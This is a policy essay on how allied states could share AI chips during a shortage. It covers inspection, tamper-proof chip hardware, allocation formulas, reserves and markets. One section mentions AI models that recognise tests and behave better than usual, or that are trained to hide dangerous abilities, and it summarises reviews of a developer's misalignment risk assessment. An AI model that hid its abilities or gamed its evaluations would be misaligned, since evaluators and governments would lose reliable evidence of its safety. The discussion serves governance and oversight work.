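Suppose allies agree that nobody will use borrowed chips for a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips could finish it within a 30-day month, which provides 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify 90% of the data centre's work, only 7.2 million chip-hours a month remain unverified, and a secret run would take almost ten months.

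Verifying the 90% is the difficult part. Inspectors could choose a few of the declared jobs, rerun parts of them and compare the results. They would have to do this in a data centre that both sides trusted to keep the work secret, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Power meters require less trust and can reveal that supposedly idle chips are in heavy use, but they do not reliably show what the chips are being used for. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could expose a state that was trying to disguise its training, although letting inspectors briefly see the code would help.

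Limiting network connections looks more promising. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its parameters, while chips that answer users mainly send out text. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full update can take about two terabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for a 500-word answer. An operator could give 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still serve users but would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing equipment, along with inspectors to check that nobody alters the cables.

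Developers are getting better at training across separate sites with less traffic between them, which weakens this limit. Several sites with about 5,000 chips each might together complete a large training run, so inspectors may also have to watch fairly small data centres.

### Purpose and theft

Suppose country A borrows 4,000 chips to read hospital scans. The host can compare the chip-hours A uses with the number of scans its hospitals produce. If those chip-hours are enough to read a hundred times that many scans, the host has good reason to ask questions. But if A runs a general-purpose model, it can use the same program to summarise a patient's notes or plan a cyberattack, and the host cannot tell which it is doing without reading the text.

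People can sometimes reveal breaches that technical monitoring misses. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work well for many kinds of commitment, and governments can use both now. Both methods depend on someone knowing about the breach and being willing to talk.

To check security against theft, auditors can examine the guards, staff checks and network defences, and hire specialists to attempt a break-in. Slow outside connections also give guards time to notice a theft, since copying two terabytes at 10 megabits a second takes more than 18 days. But a careful thief may leave no trace, so a fair condition would require companies to take the agreed precautions, which auditors can confirm more easily than the absence of theft.

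### Chips that enforce limits themselves

The tamper-proof device proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would take over much of this work. It would seal the AI chip, its memory and a second processor in one enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the second processor, which could then:

- report the chip's rough location
- add up the computing that went into a model and confirm that the total was below a limit, without revealing the exact figure
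- encrypt a model so that only approved chips could run it
- refuse large jobs unless the owner held a current licence.

If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its private key and could also destroy the chip. It might need an update about every three months to keep working, which would let the states in charge revise the rules as AI changed.

No such device is ready to install. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. According to the proposal, early versions may be less secure and may enforce only simpler rules. A flaw in the enclosure, or a dishonest supplier of its parts, could compromise many chips at once, so the proposal calls for a fully open design that every state can examine.

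### Why safety is hardest to check

Inspectors can count chips and measure power, but they have no comparable measure of whether an AI system is safe. Tests show how a model behaves only in situations the testers have thought of. A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Its developer may also have trained it to hide a dangerous ability, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls "a very difficult open problem", even with the paper's own device on every chip.

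Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how hard it is for even a cooperative developer to demonstrate safety. The report assessed the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low based on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm. But it acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

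In October, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

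If a sharing agreement had required "low risk", Anthropic's models would presumably have passed. But a finding based on what current models cannot do may stop being true when the company trains a better model. A chip count also becomes outdated, but inspectors can correct it from sales records.

More access helped only up to a point. METR then used extensive private data to assess in more depth how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers had to trust its judgement. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section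 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A foreign inspector would face the same problem with less goodwill. One government might accept that another's laboratory has secrets, but it would find it hard to accept a verdict based on evidence it could not see.

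Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about access is the most serious one for an agreement between states. Inspectors would need a legal right to enter and to see agreed kinds of evidence, as nuclear inspectors have.

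Allies could avoid part of the difficulty by requiring specific actions instead of a safe result. A government could require its developers to run agreed tests before releasing a model, admit outside evaluators, and report accidents within a fixed time. The other allies can check whether the developers did these things. A developer could take all these steps and still build a dangerous system, but each state would know in advance what it had to do to keep its share of compute.

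### Certifying states before a crisis

When a trigger is reached, officials may have only days to decide who receives compute. Inspectors could not visit a dozen countries in that time, and governments that had never agreed on access for inspectors would first have to negotiate it.

New hardware takes longer still, since operators keep their old chips for years. But if the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, chips made after a new rule begins would supply about 70% of the total within a year and 91% within two. A blockade that stopped deliveries would halt this changeover.

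The simplest solution is to inspect states in normal times, as nuclear inspectors do. Each state would open its data centres to inspectors, complete its part of the register and pass the agreed laws. It would then receive a certificate with an expiry date. In a shortage, officials would only have to look up which states held a valid certificate.

Different parts of the certificate should expire at different times. A chip count could stay valid for a year if sellers reported new deliveries during that time. Safety judgements become outdated sooner. METR published its reviews in October and November, three to four months after the models they covered, and a state could have trained a more capable model by then.

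Certification is also weak evidence of what a state will do once the shortage begins. A government with plenty of chips has no need to divert borrowed ones from hospitals to a training run, but it may be more tempted when chips are scarce. Allies therefore need some way to respond if a state breaks its commitments after sharing has begun.

### Releasing chips in instalments

Suppose country A is due to receive 12,000 chips. The supplier could send 3,000 at the start of each month for four months, releasing each batch only after inspectors had checked the previous one. If A broke its commitments after the second delivery, it would keep the 6,000 chips it had but not receive the rest.

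Delivering the chips in instalments limits the supplier's loss, but it leaves A with less computing when A needs it most. Over the four months, A would have 48,000 chip-months of computing if all the chips arrived at once, but only 30,000 with instalments, more than a third less. The difference is smaller if the factory can produce only 3,000 chips a month for A anyway. Instalments therefore suit a shortage of new chips better than the sudden loss of a data centre.

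The supplier's leverage ends with the last delivery, unless A expects to need more chips later. Operating licences that expire could extend it, because A would need a renewal to keep using chips it already had. Foster intends to introduce a bill requiring licences to operate advanced AI chips, and a chip's licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. Such licences would give the supplier continuing control, but A might reasonably object that it no longer had secure possession of machines in its own buildings.

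### Lending computing time

If A instead borrows time on chips in another country, the host can begin monitoring at once. The host controls the building, the power and the network, and can examine them without a foreign inspector's permission. It knows how many chips A is using, can keep them off the fast connections that a large training run needs, and can stop a job within minutes.

But A may not want the host to see its work, which could include medical records, bank customers' accounts, or company designs that a competitor in the host country would like to read. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed area that the machine's operator should not be able to see into. Both sides approve the program first, and A's data stay encrypted outside the sealed area. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded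 state, and here the host would have the machines in its own building.

Even with perfect sealing, the host can confirm that A is running the approved program but not what A uses it for. The more privacy A has, the less the host can check the stated purpose. For ordinary public services, the best compromise is probably to let the host approve the program and count the chip-hours while A keeps its data private. A would do better to keep military work and its most sensitive records on its own chips.

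The host might also cut A off, perhaps over a dispute unrelated to AI. Spreading the work across several countries would reduce the damage. If four hosts each provided 2,500 of A's 10,000 borrowed chips, a decision by one of them would take away only a quarter. However, few allies have that many chips to lend, and the four hosts might not be fully independent, because American companies own many of the machines abroad.

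*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests addressing both fears by running a developer's model on protected chips that the recipient controls. The recipient could use the model privately and nobody could revoke its access, while the developer would know that the recipient could not copy the model or remove its safeguards. This would be valuable to a country that mainly needs to use an existing model, but not to one that needs chips for other work. It also depends on the same unfinished hardware.

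For an emergency lasting a few weeks, remote access seems the best of these options if A already holds a certificate and both sides have approved its essential programs. A would not have to wait for deliveries, and the host would not have to trust A with chips it could never recover. The longer the shortage lasts, the more A has to worry about depending on the host, and the stronger its case for receiving its own chips.

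A would also need to check on the host. It can time a calculation of known length to see whether it is getting 10,000 chips. It can tell whether the host's own companies have made the cuts they promised only if A's inspectors can enter their data centres as well.

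## Applying the precedents to a compute shortage

Officials could tell from certificates which allies qualify for a share of scarce compute, but they would still have to decide how large each share should be. The earlier schemes set shares in very different ways.

### The precedents compared

| Scheme | Trigger | What is shared | How shares are set | Who decides | What a refuser faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
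| Oil treaty, 1974 | Loss of 7% of supply | Oil | Past consumption, less a standard cut and a share of the reserve drawdown | IEA staff, unless governments vote to stop it | No formal penalty |
| Oil stock releases | Agreement among governments | Oil from reserves | Governments contribute by consumption; buyers compete on price | Governments | No formal penalty |
| Combined boards, 1942–45 | War | Materials and weapons | Bargaining over each good | American and British officials | Trouble finding ships |
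| International Materials Conference, 1951–53 | Shortage during rearmament | Metals and other materials | Defence first, then past civilian use | Committees of producers and consumers | No penalty |
| COVAX | Pandemic | Vaccines | Population, then risk | WHO and Gavi officials, with outside experts | No penalty for buying separately |
| Reactor fuel bank | A state cannot buy fuel anywhere | Enriched uranium | No formula | IAEA director general | No fuel if it fails the safeguards test |
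| EU and US emergency laws | Decision by the government concerned | Chips and, in the US, many other goods | Priority orders | Each government alone | Fines for companies; in the US, also prison |
| US export licences | None; they apply all the time | AI chips | Caps or separate deals | US Commerce Department | No licence |

The schemes that calculated a share for each country had no real penalty for a government that ignored the result. The fuel bank and the export licences allowed supply to be refused outright, but they guaranteed no one a specific quantity. This pattern probably arose because governments more readily accept a formula they can ignore.

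The combined boards worked as well as they did because each government had goods the other needed and the two together controlled most of the ships. A compute agreement would have more members, and one of them would own most of the machines.

### Four allies and 400,000 chips

Suppose four allies expected a million AI chips this year. A, whose position resembles that of the United States, had ordered 750,000. B and C had each ordered 100,000, and D 50,000. A blockade then cuts the supply to 400,000. A has 40% of the four countries' combined population, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%.

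The allies could divide the chips in proportion to past orders or to population. They could also meet essential needs first, such as hospitals and power grids, and divide the rest by past orders. Essential needs are 20,000 chips for A, 30,000 for B, 25,000 for C and 15,000 for D, a total of 90,000, which leaves 310,000 to divide.

| Chips | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 750,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
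| By past orders | 300,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| By population | 160,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Essential needs first, the rest by orders | 252,500 | 61,000 | 56,000 | 30,500 |

Dividing compute in proportion to past orders looks neutral, since every ally takes the same 60% cut. B, C and D would object that the rule preserves A's lead, which came from having more money to spend. Much of A's share would go to a few large companies.

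Orders are also easy to inflate. According to CNAS, chip buyers double-booked during the pandemic to secure supply. If A had doubled its orders before the blockade, it would receive about 343,000 chips instead of 300,000. Allies could prevent this by counting completed deliveries instead, but that would hurt countries that started buying late. Epoch AI estimates that the world installed 2.7 times as much new AI compute in 2025 as in 2024, so even a one-year-old base period would be badly out of date.

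A would reject the population rule, which would take another 140,000 chips from it. It could also fairly object that B would get 20,000 more chips than it had ordered. The allies could cap each country's share at its order and redistribute the excess by population. A would then receive about 171,400 chips, B 100,000, C 85,700 and D 42,900. A would still lose 77% of its order, while B would lose nothing.

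Meeting essential needs first gives A 47,500 fewer chips than dividing them by past orders, and gives every other ally more. But B, C and D would each get still more under the population rule. If every government had one vote, the population rule would win by three to one. If votes depended on orders, as they partly depend on oil consumption in the IEA, A alone could impose the past-orders rule. Negotiating the voting rules would therefore also mean negotiating the formula.

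A could also refuse to share at all. Its companies wanted 750,000 chips, so they could use the entire supply if they outbid everyone else. The main restraint on A is that it needs its allies' memory chips and lithography machines. If the allies withheld these and output fell further, A would be better off sharing under the essential-needs rule only if it could get fewer than 252,500 chips alone. The allies would therefore have to be able to cut output by at least 37%. The required cut is 25% under the past-orders rule and 60% under the population rule, so the allies need more leverage over A to secure a rule that is more generous to the smaller allies.

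### When governments exaggerate their needs

The essential-needs rule relies on governments to report their own needs. If B claims 50,000 chips for essential services instead of 30,000, its share rises by 18,000, from 61,000 to 79,000, and 15,000 of those chips come from A. If A exaggerates by the same 20,000, it gains only 5,000, because it would have received most of those chips from the common pool anyway. Small allies therefore have more reason than A to exaggerate, so A has more reason to demand inspections.

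Officials would also have to ask why an essential service needs new chips. If its data centres are unharmed, it needs new chips only to replace broken ones or to cover real growth. A country's claim of essential need is much more convincing if its data centres have been bombed.

### Counting the machines already running

If all the allies take the same percentage cut in deliveries, those that rely most on new chips lose the largest share of their expected compute. Suppose A already has 1.5 million chips installed, B has 100,000, C has 80,000 and D has 20,000. If the allies divide the new chips in proportion to past orders, A ends the year with 80% of the compute it expected to have. D ends up with only 57%, because it was relying on new chips for most of its compute.

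Officials could instead bring every ally to the same percentage of its expected compute, counting the chips it already has, as the oil formula counts a country's own wells. With 2.1 million chips in total against an expected 2.7 million, each ally would have about 78%. A would receive 250,000 of the new chips, B about 55,600, C 60,000 and D about 34,400. This is close to the result of meeting essential needs first, but it relies on a count of machines, which inspectors can check more easily than needs. However, it penalises countries that built early. A would complain, and a small ally that had prepared well might too.

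Any count of chips also has to be adjusted for their performance. Suppose half of the 400,000 chips are a new model that does twice as much work as the others. If A gets its 300,000 chips based on past orders, including all the new ones, it has 75% of the chips but 83% of the computing power.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents helps, although no single score suits every job. CNAS notes that when companies run trained AI models, performance depends partly on how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory. A chip that is excellent for training may therefore be a poor choice for running a hospital's chatbot. The simplest solution is to give each ally the same mix of chip types and let allies swap chips with each other.

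The size of the supply also depends partly on decisions about what factories make. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the American rule of January 2026 could permit exports of up to a million chips. The older models the rule covers compete with newer ones for factory capacity. Before dividing 400,000 chips, the allies would want to know what else the factories were making and for whom.

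Allies can use chips remotely, an option that oil importers never had with oil. D may have nowhere to install 30,500 chips, and a new data centre takes years to build. It could leave its chips in A's buildings and take its entitlement as computing time, about 22 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A may also give up less than the number of chips suggests, because AI companies run short of compute mainly at busy times. Anthropic, for example, has tightened its limits on users during peak hours. An ally whose working day falls during A's night could use some of the same machines when they are less busy.

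### Holding back a quarter of a share

Now suppose the allies put essential needs first and also require each government to have outside evaluators test its most capable AI models. B has not done this, so the others hold back a quarter of its 61,000 chips, or 15,250, until it does. B still has 45,750, which covers its essential needs of 30,000.

If the others divide B's missing chips according to their past orders, A receives about 12,700, C 1,700 and D 850. A would receive 83% of the chips B lost, so B could reasonably doubt any finding that A's officials helped make. The chips would also be hard to recover once A's companies had installed them.

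It would be better to install the 15,250 chips in a jointly run data centre and rent them out by the month. The rent could pay for inspections, and B could take over the chips when it passed the test. Leaving them idle would be the cleanest penalty, but it would waste computing power during a shortage.

The same penalty would affect A much less. A quarter of A's share is 63,125 chips, only 3.6% of its total compute, including installed machines, compared with 9.5% for B. To make the condition matter equally to both, the allies would have to set the penalty as a percentage of total compute. Matching B's 9.5% would mean withholding about 166,000 chips from A, roughly two-thirds of its new supply, which A would be unlikely to accept in advance.

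### Which uses should come first

Each government must also divide its share among its own users. Military demand is already growing in the United States. In May 2026 the administration was seeking $9 billion for computing at the spy agencies and moving another $800 million from other purposes to get capacity sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Carroll, a major in the US Space Force, makes the case for a sudden military claim on compute in QOSHE's *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026). In a war, armed forces may have to retrain their AI systems quickly as conditions change, which can take thousands of chips. This is a serious argument for giving the military many chips for a short time, perhaps 5,000 for two weeks, but not for putting every military program ahead of every hospital.

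The type of user is a poor guide to urgency. An army's payroll software can wait longer than a power company's controls. A hospital may depend on a commercial AI company, so cutting off "commercial" computing could cut off the hospital too. Officials would do better to ask what happens if a particular job stops for a month. That suggests roughly this order:

1. Services that protect life, including hospitals, power grids and their cyber defences, along with military operations already under way.
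2. A small fixed amount for testing AI systems and for safety research.
3. Ordinary services that businesses and the public already use.
4. Training new models, including military models that are not needed in the emergency.

Training comes last because developers can save a half-trained model and continue later. They would lose time and perhaps revenue, and their governments would worry about falling behind rivals that were still training. That worry would be strongest in a long shortage, when allies might have to allow some training to continue.

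Safety research has the least obvious claim to scarce compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) suggests that governments could allocate compute to advance beneficial AI ahead of other kinds, though its authors disagree about which such policies are wise. The practical argument is that hospitals and armies would be relying on AI systems under unusual pressure during a shortage, and someone should keep checking those systems for faults. A pause in training would also give researchers time to study existing models before more capable ones replaced them.

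Safety researchers are unlikely to get the chips by bidding. According to CNAS, Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing, while the largest technology companies planned to invest roughly $690 billion in 2026. That is about $23,000 of private investment for each public dollar. Reserving 1% of the allies' supply for safety work would take only 4,000 chips.

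A company could describe much of its ordinary development as safety research, since making a model more reliable also makes it more useful. Officials could require applicants to publish their results, but research on how to defeat a model's safeguards is sometimes too dangerous to publish, so officials would need reviewers who could read such work in confidence.

A ranking alone would let the highest-ranked group use up the whole supply, so each group also needs a limit, as American agencies had under the Controlled Materials Plan.

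### Access to American government computers

Governments and companies have shared computing in an emergency once before. In March 2020 the White House launched a consortium to give COVID-19 researchers around the world free time on powerful computers. The companies that volunteered included IBM, Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Wright, 2020). Within a week the consortium had a working procedure for granting access. It grew to 43 members from many countries, reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported over 100 projects.

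The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a blueprint for a permanent version of the consortium, describes the original's problems. The consortium had no formal agreements with its members, so it could support only work that researchers were free to publish, which excluded much of the private work on treatments. Other science projects had to wait while their machines worked on the pandemic. The consortium also relied on volunteers whose own businesses were not then competing for every chip, so it is weak evidence that companies would be as generous in a severe shortage.

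The blueprint proposed a permanent office that would prepare agreements, define triggers and hold at least one exercise a year. In August 2024, twenty experts from American agencies and universities tested the idea in two imaginary emergencies, a gas leak and a volcanic eruption. IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025) reports that unclear legal authority would hinder cooperation between agencies, and recommends clarifying that authority before a crisis. Allied governments would have the same problem across several legal systems.

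The American government's most important supercomputers are now part of the Genesis Mission, a programme that links the Energy Department's machines for AI research. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners, but no allied government. Sofi (2026) complained in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* that American companies had a detailed route to these machines, while Australia and Britain, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact, had none.

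Sofi proposes extending the companies' research agreements to both countries. American officials would approve agreed defence priorities in advance, review other projects one by one, and notify Congress of large allocations. Australia would keep control of models trained on its own submarine data. But the United States and Australia don't recognise each other's security clearances, so every researcher would need vetting twice. Australians also have reason to ask whether they would keep control of their data on American machines.

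Three months later Japan became the first foreign partner. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) says each country plans to invest $500 million over five years, if future budgets allow. Eleven joint research teams will have access to the department's supercomputers and to Japan's Fugaku.

Japan got this access by bringing money and its own supercomputer, which a poorer ally could not easily do. The agreement is for science and does not guarantee anything in an emergency. Still, it should leave Japanese researchers with working accounts and American colleagues who know them. The organisers of the COVID-19 consortium found that getting new users started took a lot of time, so already having accounts and contacts could be a considerable advantage in the first weeks of a crisis.

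### A shared reserve of chips

Some governments and companies want to prepare by setting computing aside. In February 2025 South Korea announced that it would secure 10,000 AI chips within the year, and Fortune (2025) compared the plan to stockpiling fuel or food. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to congressional leaders in May asking for "strategic compute" under government control and cited America's oil reserve as a precedent. OpenAI would benefit, since it wants the government to run OpenAI models on those machines, but it is right that secure computing is hard to find quickly.

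Separate national reserves could make a shortage worse while governments are building them. *Collective security in a fragmented world* (Miller and Morandi, 2026), a study for the London School of Economics centre CETEx, estimates this effect for minerals. Six countries and the EU have adopted or announced stockpiles. If each stockpiled enough refined material to replace 180 days of net imports, together they would need up to 34% of a year's world supply of cobalt, and more than 10% of the lithium, graphite and copper.

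The study then works out what a sudden 10% increase in demand would do to prices. It uses the supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%:

- Price increase = extra demand ÷ supply elasticity.
- Cobalt: 10% ÷ 0.32 = about 31%.
- Copper: 10% ÷ 0.35 = about 29%.

Miller and Morandi call these figures indicative. They do not count existing private stocks, which would reduce the increase, and they assume that governments buy over a short period.

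The danger is probably greater for AI chips when factories are full, as they were in early 2026, because output can hardly rise in the first year. If the four allies each wanted 90 days of expected deliveries, they would together need about 247,000 chips. Buying these in one year would take a quarter of the supply away from current users. Hoarding can also mislead manufacturers about demand. According to CNAS, they expanded to meet double-booked orders during the pandemic, lost money when the demand proved false, and have been cautious about expanding since.

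Miller and Morandi recommend that governments stagger their purchases and agree in advance on when to release stocks. Each government would hold a minimum stock and pledge part of it to an international reserve. They also advise against using the reserve to support prices. The International Tin Council tried to support prices this way and defaulted on almost £900 million of debt in 1985.

Agreed rules for releasing a reserve would suit chips too, but building the reserve through slow purchases would work less well because chips age. If the allies replaced their 247,000 chips every three years, they would have to buy about 82,000 a year indefinitely, or 8% of normal supply. If the world's compute kept growing at its 2025 rate, a reserve of fixed size would fall to a ninth of its original share of that compute in two years.

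Keeping chips idle is also expensive. Nvidia's B200 chip rented for about $5 an hour in March 2026, according to an index that CNAS cites. At that price, a government that kept 247,000 chips idle would give up nearly $11 billion a year in rent, which is hard to justify for an emergency that may never happen. It could reduce the cost by buying during a glut, when its orders would take fewer chips from other users and might help manufacturers keep their factories open.

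A reserve of machines in daily use makes more sense. The National Science and Technology Council suggested paying public computing centres for about 20% more capacity than they needed. The centres could use the extra capacity for their own work in normal times, but would have to give up a much larger share of their machines in an emergency. Carroll proposes something similar for commercial data centres, modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines agree to provide aircraft to the US military in a crisis.

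In the example, the essential needs of B, C and D come to 70,000 chips, less than 5% of A's installed machines. A could sign contracts with customers who accept interruptions in return for a lower price, then lend the machines those customers use to its allies. This would work well if B lost its data centres, but it would help little during a long halt in deliveries, because every chip lent to B would have to come from somebody already using it.

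Allies could also stockpile some inputs to chip-making, such as helium, which does not become outdated. Taiwan had no helium reserve when the Strait of Hormuz closed. A reserve would not help if a blockade kept finished chips in Taiwan, but it would protect against a helium shortage and cost much less than a stockpile of processors.

### Leaving it to prices

Allies could also let buyers compete for whatever compute remains. Rising rents give companies a reason to postpone unimportant work, without officials having to identify it, and give owners of older machines a reason to keep them running. Buyers are also less likely to exaggerate their needs when they pay for every chip-hour. These are substantial advantages over any of the formulas, especially for the many ordinary uses that officials would struggle to rank.

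The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* favours a financial market for compute, like the spot and forward markets for other commodities. A forward contract sets a price now for something delivered later, so an ally could use one as insurance. Suppose D agrees to rent 15,000 chips next year at $5 per chip per hour. If a blockade drives the price to $20, the contract saves D $486 million over 90 days. The seller bears that loss and will charge upfront for the risk, but D can decide how much protection it wants without negotiating a treaty.

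The contract is only useful if the seller can deliver. A host government could block foreign users, and D could not then get its computing at any price. Long contracts may also keep some capacity off the market, as they did in early 2026. The largest owners of AI chips also use many themselves and may prefer to keep them for their own products.

Prices also reflect what buyers can pay, which can differ greatly from what they need. An AI company that expects huge profits from its next model can outbid a hospital whose budget was fixed last year. In the example, A's companies could buy all 400,000 chips and leave B with none, even if B's data centres had been destroyed. A rich ally could protect its hospitals with subsidies, but a poor one might not be able to afford them.

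The allies could combine prices with guaranteed shares by letting countries sell part of what they receive. Under the population rule, B gets 120,000 chips. It could keep 60,000 and sell A's companies the right to buy the other 60,000. If the companies paid B $20,000 per chip on top of the manufacturer's price, B would earn $1.2 billion, and the chips would go to users who valued them highly.

A would still dislike the population rule, but it could now buy back some of what it had lost. Rich companies might outbid everyone for these rights too, so the allies would have to forbid governments from selling the share reserved for essential services. Otherwise a government short of money might sell the computing its hospitals needed.
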